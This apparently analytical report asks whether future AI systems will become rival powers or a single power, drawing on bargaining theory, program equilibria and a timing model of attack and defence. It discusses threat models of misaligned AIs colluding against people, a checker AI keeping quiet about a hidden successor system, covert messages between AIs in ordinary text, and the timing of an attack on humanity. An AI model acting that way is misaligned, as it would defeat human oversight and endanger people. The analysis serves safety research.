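# How present human decisions could make future AI systems rivals or a single power

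## What does it mean for AI systems to be rivals or to act as one?

Several organisations are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can pursue goals over long periods with little supervision, as well as skilled people can or better. If such systems gain substantial economic or military power, the number of sides they form will matter a great deal. In a multipolar outcome, several AI powers shape the future and none can override the rest. In a unipolar outcome, one AI system, or one bloc acting as a unit, can override everyone else, including people. Neither outcome has arrived as long as human governments can overrule or switch off every AI system, but companies, governments and engineers may already be making choices that make one more likely than the other.

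The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" come from the study of international relations, where polarity means the number of great powers. The Munich Security Conference, a forum on security policy, gives the usual definitions: a unipolar system has one great power without rivals, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has more than two, usually at least four or five. Writers on AI tend to drop the bipolar category and count two evenly matched AI systems as multipolar, because they are mainly interested in whether there is one power or more than one.

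The founding term for the unipolar case is "singleton", which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify. In Bostrom's view, each would be able to solve global coordination problems such as arms races. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states.

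His book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses two related terms. A project has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its lead in technology and other resources is large enough to let it achieve complete world domination. It might not use that lead to form a singleton, but Bostrom argued that a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) would be more likely to do so than a human group. The second term is "multipolar scenario", which Arnold and Dakara define in *Multipolar Scenarios* as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. Read literally, that definition includes the world today. In this report, a "multipolar outcome" also requires that several AI powers exist.

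The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how probable a unipolar scenario is, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They call this the polarity problem. An AGI, in their usage, can plan, understands what power is good for and tries to get it. They set aside whether anyone will build one. Their answer rests on a timing model of attack, defence and head start, and they tentatively favour multipolar outcomes as safer for people. They assume that AI systems cannot avoid conflict by bargaining, so the model leaves out several ways in which many systems might become one.

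### Developers, models, copies and powers

People who disagree about polarity are often counting different things. A developer is an organisation that trains AI systems. A trained model is the large file of numbers that training produces, which fixes how the system responds. A running copy is one instance of that model at work, and a developer with enough chips can run a great many at once. An AI power is a set of AI systems that acts as one side in bargaining or conflict, however many copies or developers it involves. Polarity is the number of AI powers, and the numbers of developers, models and copies are at best clues to it.

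Five companies could each train one model and run 100,000 copies of it, and the five models could coordinate so closely that every government would be dealing with a single bloc. If only one of those companies remained, it could train three versions of its model for three mutually hostile governments, each version loyal to its own client, and run 100,000 copies of each.

| | Five companies, one bloc | One company, three hostile clients |
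|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 1 |
| Trained models | 5 | 3 |
| Running copies | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| AI powers | 1 | 3 |

The figures are invented, but writers have taken both columns seriously. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to the fifth chapter of Bostrom's book, points out that the copies of one AI program could together outproduce the rest of humanity and still hold no decisive strategic advantage, because different parties might control different copies. She adds that new technologies usually turn out this way. A company might also sell modified versions of its system to many organisations, in which case its AI has "taken over the world" only in the sense that a popular operating system has. Thane Ruthenis, in *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying*, imagines a leading laboratory that deliberately creates several AGIs at once,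 hoping they will check one another. He expects them to side with each other instead.

AI powers are harder to count than developers, models or copies, because sides become visible only when there is something to dispute. The count also depends on the dispute. For example, a country that acts as one party at a peace conference divides into many at its own elections. A workable test is whether two groups of systems would take opposite sides, with a real chance of conflict, if their interests diverged on something important. If they would, they are two powers, even if they cooperate every day until then.

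### Four routes from many to one

Unification happens when AI systems that could have opposed one another come to act as one side. The most direct way is for one system to defeat the others, either by disabling them or by keeping them from ever reaching its level. This can happen without a war. Bostrom describes an agency that uses its technological lead to stop everyone else from catching up, especially in the fields that affect its own security. Whether defeat succeeds depends heavily on lag time, the time between the first and the second developer or AI system reaching a given capability.

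AI systems could also unify by agreement. They might strike a lasting bargain, or even merge by handing their resources to a joint successor that pursues a compromise between their aims. The obstacle is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it later. Bostrom sketches one way around this, using a code of conduct that requires its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can monitor and enforce it, outsiders do better by joining, and the code spreads until everyone is under it. If the code is detailed enough to steer the conduct of the whole world, the result is a singleton formed without conquest. An ordinary treaty falls well short of this because the parties remain separate powers that can each withdraw.

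A third possibility is that AI systems may act alike without any agreement, because they are similar enough that each does what the others would have done. This depends on their homogeneity, the degree to which they share design, training, values and ways of reasoning. Bostrom allowed for something close to this when he wrote that agents who all converge on the same values would together amount to a singleton. The kind of similarity matters, because systems with the same design can still have opposed interests. Two identical systems that both want the same forest preserved have nothing to fight over, but if each wants the forest for itself, their likeness may not help them much.

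Finally, humans can combine AI projects themselves. Governments can nationalise laboratories, companies can buy each other, and states can agree to build one system together. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that the more hopeful scenarios in which advanced AI arrives soon mostly involve laboratories working closely with a government or being taken over by one. *Superintelligence* earlier suggested that large powers might want to take control of AI projects if they expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems. Such a step immediately reduces the number of developers, but it reduces the number of AI powers only if the systems then act together, which systems under one owner might not do.

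*God Hates Singletons* (2023), published in the magazine Palladium, raises an objection that applies to all four routes. It argues that the weak point of the singleton hypothesis is the assumption that power and thought can be unified in one stable agency at all. Bostrom had anticipated part of this objection, since his singleton may contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. But the agency at the top must still stay unified, and for a very long time if the outcome is to be permanent. How an AI power made of millions of copies would manage this is an open question, and a unipolar outcome might later become multipolar.

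### Three grades of rivalry

Rivalry covers everything that AI powers do against one another, from competition under law to armed standoff to war. In competition under law, the powers seek customers, contracts and resources, and some authority can settle their disputes and enforce the settlement. That authority might be a human state or an institution that the powers have set up between them. In an armed standoff, no such authority exists, and each side could do the other serious harm but holds back because of the consequences. In war, they inflict that harm by attacking each other's computer systems or using physical weapons.

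Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's timing model concerns the two upper grades. They define an attack as any action that permanently disempowers another actor that has not mounted a defence. If the defence is ready in time, both sides survive in a standoff, which they describe as a long-term adversarial relationship. They also worry about a long war that nobody wins and in which humanity becomes a "civilian casualty".

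Rivals can move from lawful competition to a standoff or violence. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI rights for human safety*, compare misaligned AI systems and humans to nations with incompatible goals, whose strategic competition can become violent, and they consider existing legal institutions unprepared for it. The same worry applies between AI powers. Their competition stays lawful only while courts can enforce rulings against them. Otherwise it becomes a standoff, whatever laws exist.

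Far less work exists on worlds with very many AI systems than on singletons. In a December 2025 talk (*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*), Millidge uses the term "AI polytheism" for the case where these systems are in some economic or military equilibrium, which he considers underexplored. He argues that with a single system, people at least know what they would have to get right.

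### Whose aims the systems pursue

AI systems can become rivals or act as one, by any route and to any degree, whether or not they share human aims. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that conflict with what humans want, and does so when it matters. Aligned systems can still be rivals, because humans want different things from each other. Two systems that faithfully serve governments hostile to each other could fight a war whose causes are, in some sense, entirely human. They could also unify if their governments made peace. Misaligned systems may fight because their aims conflict with each other as well as with human wishes, or they may find that they gain more by uniting against humans.

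If all the systems are aligned, whether they unify or stay rivals resembles an ordinary political question. People would have strong views about who commands the single power or how to keep several from fighting, but each AI power would have at least some humans behind it. Misaligned systems would not, and both outcomes look dangerous. If they unify, no AI power has a reason to side with people, and if they stay rivals, people may be caught in the fighting. A measure that guards against one danger may also increase the other. For example, reliable ways to make and check promises could prevent a war between AI systems, but they would also make it easier for the systems to collude, which means coordinating against the interests of the people who deployed them. Collusion can fall well short of unification. Two trading systems that fix a price are colluding even if they compete over everything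 else.

The mixed case, in which some systems are aligned and some are not, is harder still, and nobody can rule it out in advance. An aligned power might protect people against a misaligned one, but it might also lose, or accept a compromise that gives away part of what people wanted. People making decisions now can't know which systems will turn out to be aligned. For example, a rule that spreads chips evenly over five developers strengthens an aligned system and a misaligned one by the same amount.

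### What counts as a present decision

A decision counts as a present decision here if someone can make it now, it can causally affect the later outcome, and its effect persists whatever the AI systems themselves choose. A superintelligence's decision to attack another does not count, because no human makes it. People may also have only a short time to make the decisions that do count. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some measures, such as agreements to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion begins.

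The hardest requirement for a human decision to have a lasting effect is that the effect survive the AI systems' own choices. A parliament could pass a law this year against AI systems making contracts with each other, and it might well shape the market for a while, but systems strong enough to shape the future could presumably ignore it. An effect can last in roughly two ways. It can fix a material fact that the systems then have to work with, such as who holds the data centres, or it can shape what the systems want and believe, so that their own choices sustain the effect. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that influencing the systems' beliefs and values is more feasible than changing attack, defence or lag times directly. That may be right, but it depends heavily on training having worked as intended, which is in doubt if the systems are misaligned.

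Six kinds of decision might affect whether future AI systems become rivals or act as one. These kinds overlap. For instance, a new company adds a developer and may also shorten the leading developer's head start.

- Developers and governments can lengthen or shorten the lag time between the leader and the next in line, and can invest early in defences.
- Governments can let many independent developers work on advanced AI, or push the work into a few hands.
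- Engineers can train systems on different data, designs and values, or let them grow alike.
- Governments and investors can concentrate or spread compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power on which AI systems are trained and run.
- Companies and states can make precommitments, promises or mechanisms fixed now that are meant to constrain a later choice, for example about sharing power.
- Developers can train or reward AI systems to compete with one another, to report one another, or to keep the peace.

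## When would AI systems with different goals fight, bargain or merge?

Two AI powers that want the same thing can fight over it, agree to divide it, or hand it to a joint successor. Political scientists have studied how states choose between fighting and dividing, and most of their reasoning would apply to AI powers too, because it only requires two sides that have aims, can hurt each other, and have no authority above them to enforce a deal.

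### Why rivals would usually rather settle

The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight. War destroys things that somebody could have kept, so both sides would do better to settle beforehand whatever the war would decide. An explanation of a war must therefore show why the two sides failed to find a deal they both preferred, not just that one or both expected to gain from fighting.

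Suppose that AI powers A and B contest 100 units of land. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the winner would take everything. Each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting, whether or not it won. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B, so any split that gives A between 50 and 70 units leaves both better off than war. This bargaining range is 20 units wide, equal to the two sides' combined losses from fighting. In Fearon's general version, which scales the whole stake to 1, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and the *c*'s are each side's losses from fighting.

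The result depends on a few assumptions. Both sides must recognise that there is some true probability of winning, even if they estimate it differently. Neither side can like gambling, because one that prefers an even chance of everything to a certain half may want war even when a fair split is available. Fearon thought few state leaders had this preference, but nobody knows whether training could produce AI systems that do.

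The stake must also be divisible, and a throne, for example, is not. Fearon found indivisibility a weak explanation for war, because the sides can usually add payments, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and argued that disputes over indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. Two claimants could draw lots for a throne, but the loser might not honour the result.

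### Why settlements fail anyway

A deal can fail because the sides disagree about who would win a fight. If A thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning and B thinks it has a 0.7 chance, A will demand at least 50 units and B at least 60, but there are only 100. They could share their estimates, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so neither can trust what the other reports.

Each side may also have a reason to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew much more about both armies than Russia did. But as Fearon points out, the Russians would not have believed a Japanese boast, and Japan might have ruined its war plan by explaining it. An AI power that had found a flaw in a rival's computer security would face the same difficulty,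 because the rival could repair the flaw once it learned of it.

Settlements can also fail when the two sides agree on the facts. Suppose both know that one side, A, will see its chance of winning rise from 0.6 now to 0.9 next year, perhaps because it is building data centres faster.

| | A's chance of winning | War is worth to A | War is worth to B | A's share in any deal both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
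| Now | 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 50 to 70 |
| Next year | 0.9 | 80 | 0 | 80 to 100 |

B can get at most 20 units from a settlement next year but can expect 30 from fighting now, so it fights. A permanent split of 65 units for A and 35 for B would have been better for both. A could offer that split today, but next year it would do better by breaking the deal and demanding 80, and no one could stop it. This is a commitment problem, and it can lead to a fight even if B neither fears an attack nor misunderstands A, as long as B expects to get less from the later settlement than from fighting now.

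The example assumes that A cannot give B something now that B gets to keep. Fearon's own model allows such transfers. The two sides divide a stream of benefits period by period, and A can let B have all of the first period's benefits while B is still strong. Whether this is enough to prevent war depends on B's patience. Suppose each period's benefits are worth 1 and a war reduces B's payoff by 1. As before, A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.9 after the first period.

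- If B values each period half as much as the one before, the whole stream is worth 2. Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 2 − 1 = −0.2, so B takes the payment of 1 and gives in afterwards.
- If B values each period nine-tenths as much as the one before, the whole stream is worth 10. Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, so a payment of 1 no longer buys peace.

AI systems that care about the distant future would be extremely patient, and so very hard to buy off.

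The problem gets worse when the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it could not trust Stalin not to use them to press for more. Fearon treats this as another commitment problem, since each concession strengthens the side that receives it. The same is true of compute. If B handed A a tenth of its data centres to keep the peace, A would be in a stronger position to ask for the next tenth.

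An advantage to striking first also shrinks the bargaining range. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first but only 0.45 if B did. A now needs at least 65 units to prefer waiting and B needs at least 45, for a total of 110, which is again more than the 100 available. Fearon doubted that this has often caused a war by itself, since Europe's armies had similar technology for years before July 1914. He thought preventive motives, in which a declining side attacks a rising one, were more common, though usually mixed with private information.

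AI might cause such a war before any AI power exists. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to human states and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems.

### Merging instead of trading

AI systems may have a way around the commitment problem that states lack. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AI systems that want to cooperate with two companies in the same position. The companies can trade, in which case they have to bargain over and enforce every contract, or they can merge, in which case they have to keep managers and staff working for the new owners. Dai argued that AI systems could avoid this second cost, because they could design the merged system from scratch to want what they had agreed on. The merger would go roughly as follows:

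1. The two systems agree on a compromise between their aims. In Dai's version this is a weighted average of their utility functions, where a utility function is a rule that scores every possible outcome by how much a system wants it.
2. They design a third system to pursue the compromise.
3. Each checks that the third system will in fact do so.
4. Both transfer all their information and physical assets to it.

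Suppose two AI systems, A and B, have 50 sunny sites and 50 cold ones to divide. A gets 2 points of value from a sunny site and 1 from a cold one, and B the reverse. If they split both kinds evenly, each gets 75 points. If they merge into a successor that gives equal weight to both their goals, it would use every sunny site for A's goals and every cold one for B's, so each would get 100. Trade could also get each of them 100 points, but they would still have to guard against each other.

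If A and B valued every site equally, a successor that gave A's aims a weight of 0.6 would use all the sites for A, because each one would score higher that way. To share the sites, the parties would have to write the division itself into the successor's aims.

A merger would also prevent the war in the earlier example. If A and B handed everything to a successor today and reserved 35 of the 100 units for B's aims, A could not exploit its greater strength next year because it would no longer exist as a separate power.

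All of this depends on verification. Dai thought it would be much easier to check a new system while it is being built than to prove what code an existing one is running. But each side must also make sure that the other has handed over everything and kept no hidden chips or spare copies of itself. Dai considered a variant in which systems rewrite themselves to share an aim, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. He noted that this process might stop at two powers, because no third party would be left to verify the changes made by the last pair.

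The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that powerful AI systems would keep the peace among themselves by law, and that the same law would protect human property. Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) argues that if AI systems can merge, they don't need law to keep the peace, so it would be futile to preserve human legal institutions for that purpose.

The post also raises a problem for people who want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that humans can shut them down or change how they work. A corrigible system could probably not merge with one that isn't, because the merged system would have to be both open and closed to human correction. If merging brings large advantages, corrigible systems would miss out on them.

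### Programs that can read each other

If AI systems could inspect each other as thoroughly as they could inspect a proposed successor, they might be able to cooperate without merging. The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does. If they play only once, neither can punish the other later, so both defect and get nothing.

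This changes if each player submits a computer program that reads the other's program before choosing a move. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 were the first to show how such programs can cooperate. Their program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects. Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains, a program equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium of the larger game in which players choose programs instead of moves.

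The original program is brittle because changing a single character in one copy makes both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaced text matching with a search for proofs. A simple program of this type cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program do cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.

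If the statement "both programs cooperate" had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, making the statement true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement itself. Both programs then find the proof and cooperate, provided they can search through long enough proofs. Such programs do not need identical code, and they never cooperate with a program that defects against them.

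Reading each other's code does not guarantee that programs will cooperate, however. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, and proves that the sceptical program always exploits it. When two trusting programs meet, each finds a proof that the other will defect, so both defect.

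AI systems may know only a little about each other, for example that they belong to the same model family. Duclaux and colleagues gave eight small programs partial clues about their opponents and let the programs that scored well become more common. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that it faced a suitable partner. When the required confidence was 80% and the clues concerned behaviour, mutual defection prevailed when the clues removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48%, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. When the required confidence was 50%, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough for cooperation. When it was 100%, only full transparency was enough.

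These are toy programs, and nobody has shown that large neural networks behave the same way. The single sharp threshold also depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, although high transparency still led to cooperation under the opposite assumption. Even so, AI systems probably don't need complete knowledge of each other to cooperate, and they probably need more of it the more cautious they are. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation in these experiments as a model of collusion, so they see the results as a warning.

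### Would misaligned systems ally whatever humans do?

Some people hope to keep misaligned AI systems in check by setting them against each other. Pessimists about AI alignment often object that sufficiently capable systems will find a way to cooperate no matter how people set them up.

Suppose one AI system designs a complicated machine, and a second system with very different goals checks the design for hidden dangers. The designer could hide inside the machine a new AI system built to divide the world between the two of them. Human inspectors would miss it. The checker would find it, but half the world is worth more to the checker than any reward people could offer for reporting the trick. People can't join the bargain because they can't reliably tell from a superintelligence's code what it will do. On this view, the natural outcome with twenty such systems is that they cooperate with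 each other and leave humanity out.

Ruthenis expects mutually misaligned AGIs to side with each other. He finds the argument about reading code plausible but unnecessary, and relies instead on the observation that powerful parties can usually talk to each other faster and more precisely than to the weak. He imagines a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they also meet far more often. Each soon learns what the tribe has offered the other and uses that offer as leverage in their wider negotiations. The powers eventually strike a deal that the tribe could not have matched even if it had been invited to the talks.

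Both versions of the argument hold only if information and commitment problems are small between AI systems and remain large between AI systems and people. The second condition seems likely if the systems are far more capable than people, but the first is much less certain.

There is some evidence that AI agents will cooperate even to their own detriment. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that, in the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. But those agents were working towards a shared goal, so the incidents are weak evidence of how systems with conflicting aims would behave.

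### Reasons to doubt a lasting alliance

Today's AI systems are neural networks that contain no written formula for their goals, so two of them could not merge by averaging their utility functions. Reading each other's code would probably do little to build trust, because a network's values are hard to identify from its code. Defenders of the merger argument reply that more capable systems could find the parts of a network that encode its values, or build a successor around a compromise without writing a formula. They add that systems with simple, separable aims would have an advantage because they could merge.

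That may eventually be right. But building a successor that reliably pursues a chosen aim requires solving the alignment problem, and misaligned systems would exist because human developers had failed to solve it. The first dangerous systems may be no better at it than those developers, in which case there could be a period when AI systems can threaten people but can't yet merge with each other.

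AI systems' ability to coordinate will also probably grow gradually. If they are only somewhat better at it than people when they begin to gain real power, people may see alliances forming in time to respond. In the meantime, AI systems may find it easier to work within human law than to overthrow it, as powerful people and companies usually do. But gradual growth need not stop at a safe level, and it may be hard to see, since AI systems could hide messages to each other in ordinary text.

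Agreements between AI systems may in some respects be harder to enforce than agreements between people. The police can find a person who breaks a contract because a person has only one body, but a program can break a deal and survive as a copy on another continent. This is a particular problem for mergers, which require each side to give up everything it has. Data centres are much harder to conceal than copies, so a merger might still work if the parties cared mainly about who controlled the hardware.

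The objection that offers people the most hope is that AI systems with long-term aims would be mortal threats to each other. If one system aims to turn all available matter into paperclips and another aims to turn it into pencils, neither is safe while the other exists. Even a new version of the same system, with slightly different goals, would threaten the old one. Each system would then have to decide when to attack, since waiting would make it stronger but also give rivals time to appear.

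Suppose a system's chance of defeating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of equally strong AI systems starts at one and grows by half every year. After six years its chance of defeating humanity is 64%, but it must also beat about ten rivals, so its overall chance is roughly 6%. That is better than the 1% chance it would have by attacking immediately, so it waits. If instead its chance of defeating humanity grows by half every year and the number of systems doubles, its overall chance falls to about 0.2% after six years. Its best option is then to attack immediately, even with only a 1% chance of success.

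In such a world, people would see a series of failed attacks and have time to prepare. Some AI systems might also help them, since a system could gain people's trust and remove a rival by reporting the rival's plans. If one system came close to winning, all the others would have a reason to help people stop it. But the growth rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out deals between the systems, even though the dispute is about whether they would make such deals.

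### Is it a zero-sum game?

Two maximisers with different goals can both gain by avoiding war, because war destroys things that either could have used. A paperclip maximiser that cares only about the expected number of paperclips would rather have 60 units of land for certain than a 60% chance of 100 units minus whatever the war destroys. The argument that maximisers must be enemies treats their conflict as zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. That is true of how they divide the world once they have decided not to fight. The decision whether to fight is zero-sum only if fighting destroys nothing, or if one side wants the other to fail, for example if it wants there to be no pencils and the other wants to make them.

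Even so, bargains between such systems might be fragile. The bargaining range is only as wide as the combined cost of war. If the stake were a million units instead of 100 and a war still cost each side 10 units, a disagreement of more than 0.002 percentage points about the chance of winning would rule out any deal. A war between superintelligences might cost far more than that, which would widen the range. But a patient side is also harder to buy off before a shift in power. AI systems with very long-term aims therefore have the most to gain from a binding merger, and may be especially likely to fight if they can't arrange one.

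### Colonisers who fought each other

If AI systems are strong enough, each could take what it wants from people without allying with the others or agreeing on who gets what. Spanish conquistadors took over much of the Americas while fighting each other as well as the people who lived there. In 1520, a year before he captured the Aztec capital, Hernán Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Rivalry among the Spaniards did not save the Aztecs or the Incas.

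This is a serious problem for the idea that conflict between misaligned systems would be enough to protect humanity, but the analogy has limits. The conquistadors also depended on local peoples who joined them against old enemies, and they came from a continent their opponents could not reach. AI systems will start out in data centres that people own and can switch off, at least for a while. Rivalry between AI systems is more likely to help people if they still hold something the rivals need and use it while the rivals still depend on them.

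### What human decisions could touch

Fearon's theory and its extensions to AI suggest four things that people could influence in advance. The first is how much AI systems know about each other. If independent inspectors measured each system's strength, the systems would be less likely to fight because of a mistaken estimate. But systems that know more about each other's inner workings may find it easier to collude. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that developers should control how much AI agents can learn about one another. People might be able to publish facts about each system's strength, such as how many chips it runs on, while keeping its weights and code from the others.

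The second is the ability to commit, which can help AI systems keep the peace but also collude against people. In the worked example, an institution could prevent the war by guaranteeing B its 35 units next year. The same institution could guarantee a misaligned system its share of a world taken from people. Its effect on people depends largely on whether it protects them too, and whether it can still enforce their claims once they are the weakest party.

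The more the sides would lose by fighting, including gains from trade, the wider the bargaining range. If A and B each lost 20 units in a war, rather than 10, fighting now would be worth only 20 to B, while a settlement next year could give it as much as 30, so B might wait. The same holds between AI powers and people, as long as people produce something that an attack on them would destroy.

The last variable is how fast power shifts. In the example, B fights because A's chance of winning jumps to 0.9. If it rose only to 0.7, a settlement next year could still give B up to 40 units, more than the 30 it expects from war. Fearon notes that a rising state may even gain by limiting its own growth, because that makes attacking it less attractive. But slower shifts can still leave a single power. A could gain a little every year, never enough to make war worthwhile for B, until B had nothing left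 to bargain with.

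## When does a head start leave only one AI system in power?

If power shifts gradually, two AI powers have time to bargain. A large head start may leave no such time, because the leader could disable its rival before the rival can protect itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built the Lag-Attack-Defense timing model to work out when this would happen.

### Attack time, defence time and lag time

The simplest version of the model has two AGIs. The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the laggard sets up a defence as soon as it can. Neither can start until it has finished its takeoff, which begins when the system comes into existence and ends when it is pursuing its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence. Three other durations matter:

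- Attack time is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and set up a defence.
- Lag time is the gap between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the laggard's.

Suppose the clock starts when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader is the only survivor if its attack comes before the laggard's defence is ready:

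takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels:

**attack time < defence time + lag time**

If both systems take off at the same speed, it makes no difference whether takeoff lasts a week or a decade, because a slower takeoff delays the attack and the defence equally. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that the speeds might differ, since the constraints that keep a system aligned could also slow it down. An aligned system that started later would then also have to make up for its slower development.

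The condition favours the attacker. If defence takes at least as long as attack, the leader wins however small its head start is, because the laggard starts later. The leader also wins if its head start is longer than the attack time, because it can then strike before the laggard has finished taking off.

### When scarce resources save the laggard

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's main example, attack takes 100 units of time, defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. If the units are days, the leader attacks on day 100 after its takeoff, one day before the follower's defence would be ready, so only the leader survives. If both systems had fewer resources, such as chips, and took 50% longer to do anything, attack would take 150 days and defence 75, but the lag would still be 51. The follower's defence would then be ready on day 126, before the attack, and both systems would survive.

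More generally, if scarcity multiplies attack and defence times by *k*, the laggard survives when *k* × attack time is greater than *k* × defence time + lag time. Rearranged, the condition is:

***k* × (attack time − defence time) > lag time**

| Attack time | Defence time | Lag time | Slowdown needed to save the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 51 | More than 1.02 times |
| 100 | 50 | 200 | More than 4 times |
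| 100 | 90 | 51 | More than 5.1 times |
| 100 | 120 | 51 | None is enough |

The original example is an easy case, since a slowdown of just over 2% would have been enough. If defence is slower than attack, scarcity only widens the leader's advantage.

If AI systems worked ten times faster but human developers still set the lag, attack would take 10 days and defence 5, but the lag would still be 51 days. The leader would then win easily. Faster AI systems therefore make a given head start more dangerous, at least when defence is quicker than attack.

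But scarcity might also lengthen the lag. If the laggard's developer has to wait 50% longer for its chips, the lag grows from 51 days to 76.5. The defence is ready on day 151.5, just after the attack on day 150. When all three durations grow in proportion, the outcome stays the same. Limiting resources helps the laggard only if it slows what the systems do after takeoff more than it slows the laggard's arrival.

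### Is defence slower than attack?

Nobody can measure these durations yet, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign probabilities to them. In their example, someone expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days. This person gives a 90% probability that the lag is the longest of the three and a 2% probability that defence is. The leader wins in both cases, so the chance of a single survivor is at least 92%. In the remaining 8% of cases, attack takes longest, and there may or may not be a single survivor.

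They also try probability distributions. When the lag averages 60, the attack time 6 and the defence time 3, a single survivor is almost certain. When those averages are 15, 30 and 3, the chance is about 0.3%. The model can therefore support almost any forecast, depending on the estimates used.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use cybersecurity research to argue provisionally that defence is probably slower. Suppose a computer system has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find. If the attacker and the defender each find one, there is a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker plans to use. If the defender finds and fixes 90 of them, an attacker that finds one at random has a 10% chance of getting in. Attackers therefore tend to have the advantage when both sides invest little, but defenders may gain it when both invest heavily.

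However, that advantage is usually one of cost, and the model needs a difference in time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) compares offence and defence by the investment each side needs to win. It also notes that heavy investment favours defenders only if they make it. Leading technology companies probably will, but other organisations may not. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws on a study of cyber conflict by Rebecca Slayton, who argued that the balance depends on the cost of building and managing capable organisations, which differs between actors. On that view, there may be no general answer to whether attack is faster than defence. A developer that has already checked its systems for flaws could have a much shorter defence time than a rival with equally capable AI.

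### How long must the head start be?

Lag time depends partly on the number of developers, because the gaps between them are smaller when there are more of them. It also depends on whether capabilities grow steadily or in jumps, since a developer that makes an unexpected jump may be alone at the new level for some time.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. He argues that AI systems could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) offers a reason to doubt that such a lead would be enough. Very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals that have only today's systems, but not over rivals just slightly behind.

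A rival could also shorten its lag by theft. *Against racing to AGI* argues that current security cannot stop states from stealing a trained model. If so, a skilled rival could catch up by copying the leader's. In the main example, a theft that cut the lag from 51 days to 20 would let the laggard finish its defence on day 70, well before the attack. But theft would not help if defence takes longer than attack.

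### When would the leader choose to attack?

So far the leader has attacked automatically. In a second version of the model, it compares what it expects from attacking with what it expects from restraint. Let *p* be its chance of success. Attacking is worth *p* × victory + (1 − *p*) × failure, so the leader attacks if:

***p* > (restraint − failure) / (victory − failure)**

Suppose the leader values victory at 1, restraint at 0.6 and failure at 0. It then attacks if it thinks its chance of success is above 0.6. The other rows of the table use different invented values.

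| Victory | Restraint | Failure | Leader attacks if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.95 |

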